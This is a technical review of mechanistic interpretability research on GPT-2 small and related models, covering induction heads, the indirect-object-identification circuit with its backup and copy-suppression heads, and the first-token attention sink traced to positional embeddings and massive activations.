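This change gives every head the shift that normally requires a previous-token head. With it, induction heads formed at a different point in training, and in-context learning improved at that new point too.

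Olsson and colleagues present evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning. They consider this evidence strong and causal for small models without MLPs, but it is only correlational for large models. They could not reverse-engineer induction heads in models with MLPs, so their results for larger models show that the behaviour is widespread, but not that the same mechanism produces it.

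*Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) tested the mechanism by removing previous-token heads from Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B. In Pythia, removing eight lowered accuracy on repeated random tokens from 4.05% to zero, compared with 4.40% after removing matched random heads. In OLMo, removing nine lowered it from 1.00% to zero, compared with 2.20% after removing matched random heads. Both results fit the theory, but the models could barely do the task to begin with.

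### A second route, through position

GPT-2 could also produce this attention pattern without a previous-token head. Its positional embeddings are in the residual stream, so heads can copy a token's position just as they copy its identity. Suppose the first "D" is at position 12. An earlier head attends from the second "D" to the first and copies the embedding for position 12. The induction head then uses this embedding to form a query that matches the key at position 13, where "urs" is.

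This route changes the query, so it uses Q-composition. The QK matrix must shift a position by one, which is easy if the positional embeddings are sinusoidal, because the shift is then a rotation. GPT-2 learns its positional embeddings, so this route works only if training has given them a similarly regular structure.

Olsson and colleagues report seeing evidence of this "pointer-arithmetic" mechanism in GPT-2 but give no measurements. Their own models, like the two-layer one, keep position information out of the residual stream, so they can't use this mechanism. Results from those models therefore can't show which mechanism GPT-2 uses.

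### Which route GPT-2 small uses

Wang and colleagues tested this most directly, using path patching on the names task. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", an induction head attends from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John". If the head uses the previous-token route, changing what earlier heads write at "went" should affect the head through its keys. If it uses position, changing what they write at the second "John" should affect it through its queries.

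Patching the keys identified two main heads, 4.11 and 2.2, both of which attend mostly to the previous token. Patching the queries had no significant effect. GPT-2 has heads that could begin the positional route, such as 3.0, which detects repeated tokens, but their effect on the induction heads' queries was too small to find.

This is good evidence for the previous-token route, though only on one kind of sentence. The test patched one earlier head at a time, so it could have missed a position signal that several heads supply. It also measured the final answer rather than the induction heads' attention.

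UNPACK, Wang's map of the weights and the feature trace of the "WebM" example also link previous-token heads to induction heads' keys. In Wang's map, Head 4.11 ranks first for all five induction heads.

The map is also weak evidence against the positional route. Heads in layers 1 and 2 read GPT-2's positional embeddings more strongly than chance predicts, but almost all other heads read them less strongly than chance, and the induction heads are in layers 5 to 7. The evidence is weak because earlier layers might rewrite position in other directions, and because the result combines queries, keys and values.

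### Removing Head 4.11 and its neighbours

If Head 4.11 is the main source of the induction heads' keys, removing it should damage copying. Wang measured copying on the repeated random blocks by how much the average loss fell from the first block to the second. The loss on a token is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it. In GPT-2 small, the loss fell from 12.61 to 0.21. A loss of 0.21 corresponds to a typical probability of about 81% for each repeated token.

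Wang then used mean ablation on several sets of heads. The largest was a "community" of 30 heads that a clustering algorithm had grouped together because of their strong links in the weights. It contains Head 4.11, all five induction heads and 24 others. For each set, the controls were five random sets with the same number of heads in every layer:

| Heads removed | Copying lost | Median control | Highest control |
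|---|---|---|---|
| Head 4.11 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Five induction heads | 60.8% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| The 24 other community heads | 13.5% | 5.6% | 36.1% |
| Head 4.11 and those 24 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Whole community | 94.7% | 1.9% | 4.9% |

Removing Head 4.11 alone causes a drop of only 1.9%, despite its top ranking. Removing the 24 other heads causes a drop of 13.5%, and removing all 25 causes a drop of 72.9%. Head 4.11 therefore accounts for about 2 percentage points when the other heads are present and 59 when they are removed. These results fit the explanation that either Head 4.11 or some of the other heads can supply the signal. Head 2.2 and other previous-token heads are the obvious candidates, but Wang does not break down the effect of the 24 heads further.

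The controls show that removing an arbitrary 30 heads from the same layers usually does not stop copying. They are less informative about which heads belong in the community. Wang chose this community, out of five, because it contained the known induction heads, and those heads alone account for 60.8%. A harder test would compare removing the community with removing the five induction heads plus 25 random ones. The 72.9% result is stronger evidence on this point because it was obtained with all five induction heads in place.

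Redundancy seems to increase with model size. Removing the top five induction heads reduced copying by only 4.7% in GPT-2 medium and 3.6% in GPT-2 large, while removing their communities stopped it almost completely. Matched controls also become harder to build. In Pythia-2.8B, the community has 443 of the 1,024 heads, so the layer-matched random sets had to include 222 community heads, and removing such a set reduced copying by 90.5%. Removing random sets of the same size from outside the community reduced it by only 2.9%.

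MLPs also contribute a little. Wang ranked GPT-2 small's neurons by how strongly they write to what the five induction heads read. Removing the top 100 reduced copying by 0.6%, and removing the top 1,000 reduced it by 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for matched random neurons. Many of the strongest neurons were in layer 4, the same layer as Head 4.11.

### Deleting two directions

Wang also looked for directions in the residual stream that copying depends on. The method finds the ten directions that heads and embeddings read and write most across the whole model, then keeps the two that overlap most with the positional embeddings relative to the token embeddings. Wang deleted these two directions from the residual stream before every layer and before the unembedding, and compared the result with other two-dimensional deletions in GPT-2 small:

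| Directions deleted | Copying lost | Rise in loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Wang's pair | 92.3% | 1.6 |
| Two directions in which activations vary most | 87.4% | 7.0 |
| Two coordinates with the largest activations | 57.5% | 4.2 |
| Two main directions of the positional embeddings | 31.3% | 0.4 |
| Random pair | 0.2% | 0.1 |

Across six models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families, deleting the chosen pair reduced copying by 82–96%. The effect on ordinary text varied much more. In the three Pythia models, the loss rose by 8.1 to 9.7, so the typical probability of the right token fell by a factor of at least 3,000. A model this badly damaged would fail at almost anything, so its failure to copy provides little evidence about induction.

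The GPT-2 small result is more specific, because the loss on the first random block hardly changed (12.56 to 12.84) while the loss on the repeat rose from 0.25 to 11.89. But the loss on ordinary text also rose by 1.6, about three times the increase from removing the whole community. The random pairs are also a weak control, since two arbitrary directions out of 768 carry little information that any component uses.

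Deleting the chosen directions, which are positional, should disrupt both routes and not just the positional one, because a previous-token head also needs position to find the previous token.

### Why no single direction links 4.11 to 5.5

Merullo and colleagues found no dominant component in the link from Head 4.11 to Head 5.5's keys. Wang's ranking scores the whole matrix, so the two results are compatible if the link is spread over many directions.

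Suppose the squared composition score for this link is 40% above chance. The excess could be spread evenly over 64 equally strong components, so that each is 40% above chance and none stands out. It could also be entirely in one component, which would then score about 27 times the chance level.

An even spread would make sense for this link, because Head 4.11's output has to identify which of about 50,000 tokens came before, so that a later head can recognise any of them. An inhibition head only has to mark which of two names to avoid, and one direction is enough for that. Franco and Crovella found that Head 3.0, which also has to compare tokens' identities, uses a broad set of directions. But Merullo and colleagues' negative result comes from one pair of heads, and the other four induction heads may differ.

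The result of the two-dimensional deletion is also compatible with a broad channel. The deletion removes position at every layer, so it may stop Head 4.11 from finding the previous token, no matter how many directions the head uses to write that token's identity. Recording 4.11's attention pattern after the deletion would test this explanation.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) divided GPT-2 small's weights into learned components instead of singular directions. It started from what Head 4.11 writes at the word after the first "John" and used attribution patching at the second "John" to look for a component that uses this signal. It found one in Head 5.5 that scored among the top five on a separate test for induction. But the component seems to describe what Head 5.5 writes, so it doesn't show how many directions the head's keys read from Head 4.11.

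## Indirect object identification: a pattern traced through queries

"When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary", because John is unlikely to give a drink to himself. Wang and colleagues generated sentences for this indirect object identification (IOI) task from 15 templates, using names, places and objects that are each a single token. Across 100,000 of these sentences, GPT-2 small assigned the right name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time. The average logit difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and the right name had an average probability of 49%.

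A model can solve the task by listing the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that they say carry out this procedure. They worked backwards from the output with path patching, using sentences with three different names as the counterfactuals.

### From the output back to the repeated name

Patching each head's direct path to the output at the final "to" lowered the logit difference most for Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. On average, these "name movers" put 0.59 of their attention on "Mary", and the more they attended to a name, the more they raised its logit (correlation above 0.81). To test whether they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP and multiplied it by each head's OV matrix and then by the unembedding. For the name movers, that name was among the five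 highest logits over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The name movers copy whatever they attend to, so they are only useful here if they attend to "Mary". To find out why they do, Wang and colleagues patched the routes into the heads' queries. They did not test the keys, reasoning that "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its key to hold much information about the task. The four inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) had the largest effects. Patching all four at once shifted the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John".

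The inhibition heads attend mostly from "to" to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. Patching their values identified four earlier heads, all active at the second "John". Heads 0.1 and 3.0, which Wang and colleagues call duplicate-token heads, attend from there to the first "John". Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are induction heads, which attend to "went". There is no reason to predict "went" here, but the induction heads' output signals to the inhibition heads that "John" is repeated and where the name first appeared.

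It is less clear why the inhibition heads attend to the second "John". Patching their queries had no significant effect. Patching their keys revealed three more heads that help (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9), while 0.1 and 3.0, which help through the values, had the opposite effect through the keys. Wang and colleagues say they do not understand these attention patterns.

The circuit also leaves out the MLPs. Removing any one MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them reduced the logit difference to −1.1, so "John" then had the higher logit.

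### What the inhibition heads tell the name movers

The inhibition heads could be telling the name movers to avoid the name "John", or to avoid the position where "John" first appeared. To separate the two signals, Wang and colleagues took the inhibition heads' outputs from altered sentences and patched them into the original run:

| Sentence supplying the outputs | Repeated name | Its first position | Logit difference |
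|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John gave | John | second | 3.55 |
| Alice and Bob … Bob gave | unrelated | second | 2.45 |
| John and Mary … Mary gave | Mary | second | 1.77 |
| John and Mary … John gave | John | first | −0.99 |
| Bob and Alice … Bob gave | unrelated | first | −1.96 |
| Mary and John … Mary gave | Mary | first | −3.16 |

Changing the position always reversed the model's preference, while changing only the name never did. Let $s_\text{pos}$ be 1 for the original position and −1 for the other one, and let $s_\text{name}$ be 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name. Then

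$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,s_\text{pos} + 0.99\,s_\text{name},$$

which is within 0.5 of every result in the table. The position signal therefore has more than twice the effect of the name signal, and the two roughly add.

The position signal comes from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Patching in their outputs from sentences with the other position lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the inhibition heads did. Patching in their outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect, so the name signal must take another route. The simplest possibility is that the inhibition heads read it directly from the second "John".

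Merullo and colleagues confirmed the position signal by replacing the output of Head 8.10 with a multiple of a single direction from its weights, rather than with outputs from another sentence. Scaling this direction one way made Head 9.9 attend less to the first name, and scaling it the other way made it attend less to the second, whatever the names were.

### Before or after "and"

Wang and colleagues could not say exactly what the position signal measures. Taking the inhibition heads' outputs from sentences with longer openings left the logit difference at 3.57, so the signal is not absolute position. They expected the signal to be mostly the distance between the two mentions of "John". However, all 15 templates join the names with "and", so swapping the names changes both that distance and which side of "and" the repeated name is on.

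Kissane and colleagues used their sparse autoencoders to distinguish between these possibilities. They removed the features in attention layer 5's output at the second "John" one at a time. Only three removals noticeably lowered the average logit difference. Those three features were all active on repeated names, and their activation seemed to depend on whether the earlier mention came before or after "and".

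The researchers then tested this idea without the autoencoder, by replacing the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from other sentences. In one test, these sentences had different names, plus extra text at the start and between the two mentions of the repeated name, but that name stayed on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of its logit difference, on a scale where 0% is the result of setting the outputs to zero. In the other test, the only change was from "and" to "alongside", and the model kept 43%.

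This is strong evidence against distance as the signal, because the first test changed distance with little effect. It also counts against a general marker for "second name in the sentence", since replacing "and" leaves the order of the names unchanged. Kissane and colleagues go further and propose that the position signal is only whether a name comes before or after "and". The experiments don't establish this, because they used only one replacement, "alongside", which is a much less common way to join two names. The remaining 43% doesn't prove that there is another position signal either, because outputs from the "alongside" sentences can still carry the information that a name is repeated, while zeros cannot.

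### Head 10.7 and copy suppression

The negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to "Mary" as the name movers do but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads reduce the training loss from wrong predictions by making the model less confident.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) found that Head 10.7 does much the same thing on ordinary web text. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. In a sample of the predictions that the head affected most, 80% fitted this pattern.

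The weights support this description. McDougall and colleagues used each token's embedding after the first MLP as the head's input:

- **Output.** Attending to a token makes that token one of the ten that the head lowers most for 84.70% of the vocabulary.
- **Attention.** To represent a destination where the model is predicting a token, they used the token's unembedding vector as the head's query input. For 95.72% of tokens, the highest score then went to the same token as a source.

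GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a head that only matches identical tokens might also pass the attention test. In a control that used the processed embedding on both sides, the match was much weaker. Head 10.7 therefore responds to what the model is about to predict, not just to the token it has read.

They also measured how much of the head's behaviour this account explains. At each destination, they kept only the outputs from the 5% of source tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point. From each of these outputs, they kept only the part that lowered the source token's own logit. They then compared the damage with that from mean ablation of the head's direct effect on the output:

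$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{average KL divergence with only copy suppression kept}}{\text{average KL divergence with the head ablated}} .$$

The result was 76.9%. Restricting only the attention preserved 95.2% of the effect, and restricting only the output preserved 81.1%, so most of what the account misses is in the head's output. The account also does not predict how strongly the head will respond in a given context.

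In the names task, the name movers write "Mary" into the residual stream at "to", which changes Head 10.7's query so that the head attends to "Mary". Head 10.7 therefore attends to "Mary" partly because the model is already forming that answer. But the unembedding direction for "Mary" explains only part of this influence, so the name movers must also write something else that affects the query.

### Backup name movers

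When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, much less than expected if those heads produce the answer. Path patching on the model without them showed that other heads were now raising the right name's logit. The researchers chose eight of these other heads, each with an effect above 2%, and called them backup name movers.

These heads behave differently from one another in the undamaged model. Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 already look like weaker name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend to both names about equally and copy both, while 9.7 and 11.2 attend mainly to the repeated name. Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout, which randomly disables parts of the model during training, had made the model robust to missing heads.

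McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later head's contribution to the logit difference changed after the name movers were removed. The negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, accounted for 39% of the total recovery. Copy suppression explains why, since these heads have less to suppress when less of "Mary" is written at "to". Their part of the recovery therefore comes from weaker suppression rather than from a reserve mechanism.

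Without the name movers, the backup heads recover in a different way, by attending to "Mary" more and copying her name. The weights linking the two groups suggest that when a name mover copies a name, the backup heads attend to that name less. Removing the unembedding direction from what the name movers send had little effect on most backup heads, so their attention depends on some other signal.

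Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, treat both kinds of recovery as the result of a connection that exists before any damage. Instead of removing the original signal altogether, they vary its strength $\lambda$ from 1 (unchanged) to −1 (its value on a contrasting text) and measure a later component's contribution $E$. If the component switched on only after damage, $E$ would stay flat and then rise. With a permanent connection, it should follow a line,

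$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda ,$$

where "own" is the part that does not depend on the signal. A negative $\gamma$ means that the component contributes more as the signal weakens. In GPT-2 small's names circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed such a line, and all seven had a negative $\gamma$.

This fits the evidence from the weights and suggests that "backup" is a misleading name, at least for those seven heads. It does not explain the other three, or why training produced these opposing connections.

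### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in three ways. Let $F(M)$ be the full model's average logit difference, and $F(C)$ the average when they mean-ablate everything outside the circuit except the MLPs.

**Faithfulness** measures how closely the circuit matches the model's performance. $F(C)$ was 0.46 below $F(M)$, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. A simpler version with 13 heads, half as many, came within 0.1 of the full model. It left out the negative and backup heads and some of the weaker ones, so by this measure those heads seem unnecessary.

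**Completeness** asks whether the circuit and the model still agree after losing the same heads. For every set $K$ of heads in the circuit, the gap

$$\big|F(C\setminus K) - F(M\setminus K)\big|$$

should be small. The 13-head version fails if $K$ is the three name movers, because the full model still has its backup heads and the small circuit does not. The 26-head circuit did well on random sets and on whole groups of heads. It failed when an algorithm built sets one head at a time, choosing heads with large effects. The worst gap was 3.09, which is 87% of the full model's logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several groups (one was 2.2, 5.5, 5.8, 9.6 and 9.9), and nobody has explained what the circuit is missing in these cases.

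**Minimality** asks whether every head is needed. A head passes if removing it makes a difference after some other heads have been removed. All 26 changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, which is a low bar. The same experiments show how much the circuit depends on each main group:

| Group removed from the circuit | Heads | Logit difference left |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.62 |
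| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 2.11 |
| Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | 0.24 |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | 0.60 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 0.97 |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | 1.31 |
| Negative | 10.7, 11.10 | 4.07 |

The intact circuit scored 2.62 in these runs, compared with 3.10 in the faithfulness test. The inhibition heads matter most, since the remaining heads can barely distinguish the names without them. Removing the name movers reduces performance much less because the circuit includes their backups.

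With heads 9.9 and 10.0 already removed, removing head 9.6 raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11. Oddly, this increase is why 9.6 passed the minimality test, which counts a change in either direction.

### Sentences that repeat both names

If the model discards every name that occurs twice, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause. The logit difference fell to 1.23, and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the added text alone did not cause the errors. The rule predicts the increase in errors, but it does not explain why the model still usually ranked the right name higher.

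Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the published circuit on sentences like these and found that it did better than the full model:

| Mentions of the right name | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The circuit succeeds because of how researchers test it. The published circuit includes the duplicate-token and induction heads only at the second mention of the giver's name. The test ablates everything outside the circuit, including these heads' activity at the second "Mary", so only "John" is marked as repeated. Head 8.6 splits its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John" in the full model, but attends mostly to "John" in the isolated circuit.

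Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits on these sentences. They found that the list of heads generalised well even though the rule did not. The new circuits used all the same heads and added connections from the extra tokens, with an edge overlap of 92% for two mentions and 85% for three.

### Name order and the idea of one circuit

Averages over many sentences can also hide differences within the original task. The right name comes first in "Mary and John … John" and second in "John and Mary … John". Researchers call these orders ABBA and BABA, where A is the right name. Franco and colleagues built 3,000 prompts, half in each order, and used ACC++ to trace the signals behind attention separately for each prompt the model answered correctly. They then grouped the resulting graphs by similarity, measured as the share of connections and singular directions that each pair had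 in common.

GPT-2 small's graphs split cleanly into one cluster for each order, and the rest of the wording made no clear difference. The clusters were less distinct when the comparison used only the lists of heads and MLPs. The components therefore vary less between orders than the signals they exchange.

Franco and colleagues compared the most typical graph from each cluster to see what differed. The signals reaching Head 9.9 at the final "to" had a negative cosine similarity, so they pointed in partly opposite directions. In the BABA prompt, "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads marked "Kelly" with a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 wrote a matching signal at "to", so Head 9.9 attended to "Kelly". In the ABBA prompt, the descriptions were vaguer and mentioned parallel or repeated structures.

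The causal mask helps explain this difference. The token "Kelly" in "Jack and Kelly" can contain information about "Jack and", but "Mary" in "Mary and John" cannot contain information about what follows. It is therefore more reasonable to assume that the right name's key contains little information about the task for ABBA than for BABA.

The difference between the two clusters probably goes beyond a change of sign, though the detailed comparison rests on one prompt from each cluster and on descriptions written by a language model. Opposed signals alone could come from one mechanism. Merullo and colleagues controlled which name Head 9.9 avoided by moving along a single direction, so one mechanism could use the positive side for one name order and the negative side for the other. But the clustering recorded only which directions appeared, not their signs, so a reversal of sign would not have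 produced two clusters. The source-side signals also had a cosine similarity near zero, where a shared mechanism might be expected to give a clearer relationship.

The circuits divide differently across models, even on the same task. In Pythia-160M, Franco and colleagues found that graphs grouped by wording, such as "working at the store" or "commuting to the station", rather than by name order. Gemma-2 2B showed neither pattern clearly.

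The same heads also take part in other tasks. Merullo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small a list of objects, repeated all but one in a different order, and asked for the missing one. The inhibition heads attended to the repeated objects. With three objects, accuracy rose from 64% to 86% when they set the outputs of three inhibition components according to the right answer's place in the list. These heads seem to provide a general way of selecting an item by its place in a list, which the names task also uses.

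"The IOI circuit" is a reasonable name for a set of heads that GPT-2 small reuses across many versions of the sentence, but it does not refer to a single explanation of why Head 9.9 attends to the right name. A trace of that attention needs to treat the two name orders separately, because averaging the signals into Head 9.9 over a balanced set of prompts would cancel part of the difference between them.

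## The first-token attention sink: a pattern traced to biases and position

GPT-2 small's heads put much of their attention on the first token of a text, whatever that token is. Researchers call this pattern an attention sink. Ran-Milo and colleagues measured an average weight of 0.563 on the first token in 40-token texts, across most of the model's layers. Heads that spread their attention evenly would have averaged about 0.034.

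The sink fills the first column of most GPT-2 attention maps and can easily be mistaken for a sign that the first word is important. *The Curious Case of the BOS Token* (Dial, 2025) found that in GPT-2 small's middle layers, the first token has much shorter keys and values than other tokens, so it adds very little to the output of a head that attends to it. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) measured the same effect in GPT-2 medium, where the first token's vector in the median head is 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens. If such a head put 0.9 of its attention on the first token and 0.1 on "Mary", the contribution from "Mary" would still be about twice as long as the first token's.

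A head that attends mostly to the first token may be doing almost nothing, and researchers often exclude this attention before studying anything else. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) classified where the heads of Mistral-7B attend, and counted attention to sinks separately as each head's "rate of abstention". *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) ranked heads in Pythia models by how much removing them changed the probability of the right answer. Many of the top heads were sinks, especially early in training, and the researchers had to filter them out to find heads that had learned to attend elsewhere.

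### A bonus for one source token

Ran-Milo and colleagues started from the term of the attention score that depends only on the source token. Before the division by 8, it is

$$\Delta_j = b_Q W_K^\top x_j^\top = \sum_{d=1}^{768} g_d\, x_{j,d}, \qquad g = b_Q W_K^\top .$$

The vector $g$ depends only on the weights, so each head has one fixed $g$ of 768 numbers. A token whose residual stream is large where $g$ is large, with matching signs, gets a bonus from every later token. When Ran-Milo and colleagues calculated $\Delta_j$ for every head and token, the values for the first token were much higher than those for all other tokens, with a clear gap between them.

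The next step was to find out what makes the first token's vector so different. It holds a token embedding and a positional embedding, and the first MLP has transformed both. To isolate the positional part, they defined the effective positional encoding (EPE) of position $i$ as

$$\mathrm{EPE}_i = p_i + \mathrm{MLP}_0(p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the positional embedding and $\mathrm{MLP}_0$ is the MLP in layer 0. For the first position, three of the 768 coordinates (138, 378 and 447) are enormous, each more than 15 standard deviations from the mean. These are also coordinates where $g$ tends to be largest across the heads. Large values in the same places could still cancel if their signs disagreed, so the researchers also compared directions. The key that the first position's EPE produces points in a similar direction to the query bias in most heads, while the keys from other positions' EPEs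 tend to point away from it.

An MLP is nonlinear, so its response to $p_i$ alone might differ from what $p_i$ adds when a token embedding is also present. To test this, Ran-Milo and colleagues ran the MLP on each token with and without its positional embedding and compared the difference between the two outputs with the EPE. The median cosine similarity was above 0.82 at every position and above 0.99 at the first.

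The 0.99 similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because a few very large coordinates can determine a cosine almost by themselves. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) showed this for several models. When the three dimensions that contributed most to cosine similarity were removed in a late layer of GPT-2, the similarities between the remaining vectors explained only 35% of the variation in the original ones. The test of the EPE also left out layer 0's attention and normalisation, and including both lowered the median similarity at the first position to 0.76. The EPE is therefore a good guide to the three large coordinates that the sink depends on, but only a rough description of everything that position adds in layer 0.

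### Ten runs of the model

The parts of this circuit are the same in every run, so patching between two texts could easily miss them. Ran-Milo and colleagues instead removed or exchanged the parts. They used 100 texts each of ordinary language, mathematics problems and computer code, all cut to 40 tokens. They averaged the attention from tokens in the second half of each text to the first token, across all heads in layers 4 to 11 (layers 3 to 10 when counted from 0, as in Head 9.6).

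| Change to the model | Attention to first token | Share of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.563 | 100% |
| Set the query bias to zero in every layer | 0.251 | 45% |
| Use the second positional embedding in first place | 0.017 | 3% |
| Remove all positional embeddings | 0.099 | 18% |
| Swap the EPEs of the first two positions | 0.035 | 6% |
| Skip every MLP | 0.283 | 50% |
| Zero the key weights for the three large coordinates | 0.367 | 65% |
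| *Control:* swap the raw positional embeddings' directions | 0.557 | 99% |
| *Control:* zero the first token's embedding | 0.561 | 100% |
| *Control:* zero the key weights for three random coordinates | 0.563 | 100% |

Replacing one positional embedding, which changes a single input vector, reduces attention to the first token to half of what it would be if attention were spread evenly. Zeroing the token embedding at the first position has no such effect. These results show that the attention sink in GPT-2 small depends on the first token's position, not on which word it is.

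The controls for the EPE swap are weaker. Both swaps edit the output of the first MLP, $m_1$ at the first position and $m_2$ at the second. If $\hat u_1$ and $\hat u_2$ are the directions to exchange, the edit at the first position is

$$m_1 \leftarrow m_1 - \alpha\,\hat u_1 + \alpha\,\hat u_2, \qquad \alpha = m_1\cdot\hat u_1 ,$$

with the opposite change at the second. In the control, $\hat u_1$ and $\hat u_2$ are the directions of the raw positional embeddings, but the edit still happens after the MLP has processed them. If little of the MLP's output lies along those directions, $\alpha$ is small and the control barely changes the model. It does not show that swapping the positional embeddings at the input would leave the sink in place, and the result of replacing the first embedding suggests that it would not. A swap of the same size along random directions would have been a better comparison.

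### How necessary each part is

Ran-Milo and colleagues describe every part of the circuit as necessary. That description fits the first positional embedding but overstates the importance of the query bias. Without the bias, the first token still gets 0.251 of the attention, about seven times an even share. They acknowledge that there must be other contributors, which they leave for later work.

One candidate is a second constant in the query. LayerNorm's trained vector $\beta$ adds $\beta W_Q$ to every query, and setting $b_Q$ to zero would not remove it. Anything that the residual stream has in common at all destinations works in the same way. If $x_i = c + \delta_i$, where $c$ is the common part, the query is

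$$q_i = \underbrace{c\,W_Q + b_Q}_{\text{same for every destination}} + \;\delta_i W_Q .$$

The common part appears to be large. Dial found that the residual streams at different tokens of a short text had cosine similarities above 0.5, which is remarkably high for vectors with 768 dimensions. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the remaining sink comes from $c$.

The first token's share of attention depends on the other tokens' scores as well as its own, which may explain why so much of the sink remains when the three large coordinates have no effect on the keys. Dial also compared the keys of later tokens in GPT-2 small with the direction that coordinate 447 gives the first token's key, and nearly all of them pointed away from it. The queries point towards that direction, so ordinary tokens may often get negative scores. For example, if two ordinary tokens score −2 and −3, and the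 first token's key has lost its content and scores 0, the first token still gets 0.84 of the attention.

The MLP result is the hardest to interpret. Ran-Milo and colleagues skipped all 12 MLPs because later ones seemed to process position similarly to the first, though more weakly, so the result doesn't isolate the first MLP's contribution. Half of the sink remains when the MLPs are skipped, compared with only 6% after the EPE swap. The swap may reduce the sink more because it gives the large coordinates to the second token, which then competes for the same attention, whereas skipping the MLPs removes the signal without giving it to another token. Ran-Milo and colleagues say that transplanting the signal moves the sink to the new position, but they publish averages only for the first position.

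### Massive activations and where they form

The three large coordinates are what Sun, Chen and colleagues call massive activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024). These are single values in the residual stream that exceed 100 and are roughly a thousand or more times the median. In GPT-2 they occur only at the first token. In Llama-2 7B they also occur at the first full stop or line break, which attracts heavy attention too.

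These values behave like constants that the model depends on. Setting four of them to zero in Llama-2 7B cut its average accuracy on five question-answering tests from 68.95% to 36.75%. Fixing each at its average over many texts left accuracy at 68.94%.

When a few coordinates of a vector are very large, LayerNorm shrinks the rest to nearly zero. In GPT-2 small, coordinate 447 reaches about 3,000 at the first token. If every other coordinate were negligible, the standard deviation would be about $3{,}000/\sqrt{768}\approx 108$. Dividing by it would turn 3,000 into about 28 and an ordinary value of 1 into about 0.009. The head then receives almost the same vector whatever the first word is, which fits the finding that zeroing the word's embedding changes nothing.

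Dial independently traced coordinate 447 in GPT-2 small. He raised it slightly at the first token, after LayerNorm, and recorded the change in attention. In layers 4 through 11, attention to the first token increased for 99.9% of combinations of head and destination. This is the same alignment that Ran-Milo and colleagues found in the weights, observed here through the queries.

Head 7.0 fits the pattern, even though most of its queries have a negative product with the first token's full key. Dial found that the product became negative only when he included the key bias, which cannot change where a head attends.

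Ran-Milo and colleagues attribute the large value to the first MLP, but Dial plotted coordinate 447 after every layer and found that "the MLP in layer 2" drives the increase. That is not the first MLP, whether layers are numbered from 0 or 1. They could both be right if the first MLP writes a smaller version of the signal and a later one amplifies it. Swapping the EPEs after the first MLP would then destroy the sink by removing the signal that the later MLP amplifies.

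Other models seem to have this kind of trigger. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* that a single coordinate of the input to one MLP controls whether massive activations appear. In GPT-2 small, restoring or removing only the later MLP's output at the first token would test the two-step explanation.

The sink can form without values as large as 3,000. Dial trained a GPT-2 model in which a learned vector replaced the first token's residual stream after every MLP. The vector's values stayed between −3 and 3, but the heads still attended heavily to the first token. LayerNorm discards a vector's overall size, so a few coordinates only have to be large relative to the rest.

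Sun and colleagues went further and gave each head of a GPT-2 model its own extra key $k'$ and value $v'$, which belong to no token:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\tfrac{1}{8}\,Q\,[K^\top\;\; k']\right)\begin{bmatrix}V\\ v'\end{bmatrix}.$$

The model performed as well as a standard one, and its massive activations disappeared. Most of the attention went to the extra vectors $k'$ and $v'$, even in the early layers, so they replaced the first token as the attention sink. Fixing $k'$ and $v'$ at zero did not remove the massive activations, perhaps because a head cannot raise the score of a zero key to draw more attention away from the other tokens.

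### Moving a head towards or away from the sink

The bonus $\Delta_1$ is the same at every destination in a text, so it explains why a head attends to the first token by default but not why it sometimes attends elsewhere. Those exceptions must come from the part of the query that varies across destinations. A strong match, such as an induction head finding an earlier copy of the current token, can outscore the first token. Earlier components can also change how strongly the query matches the first token's key.

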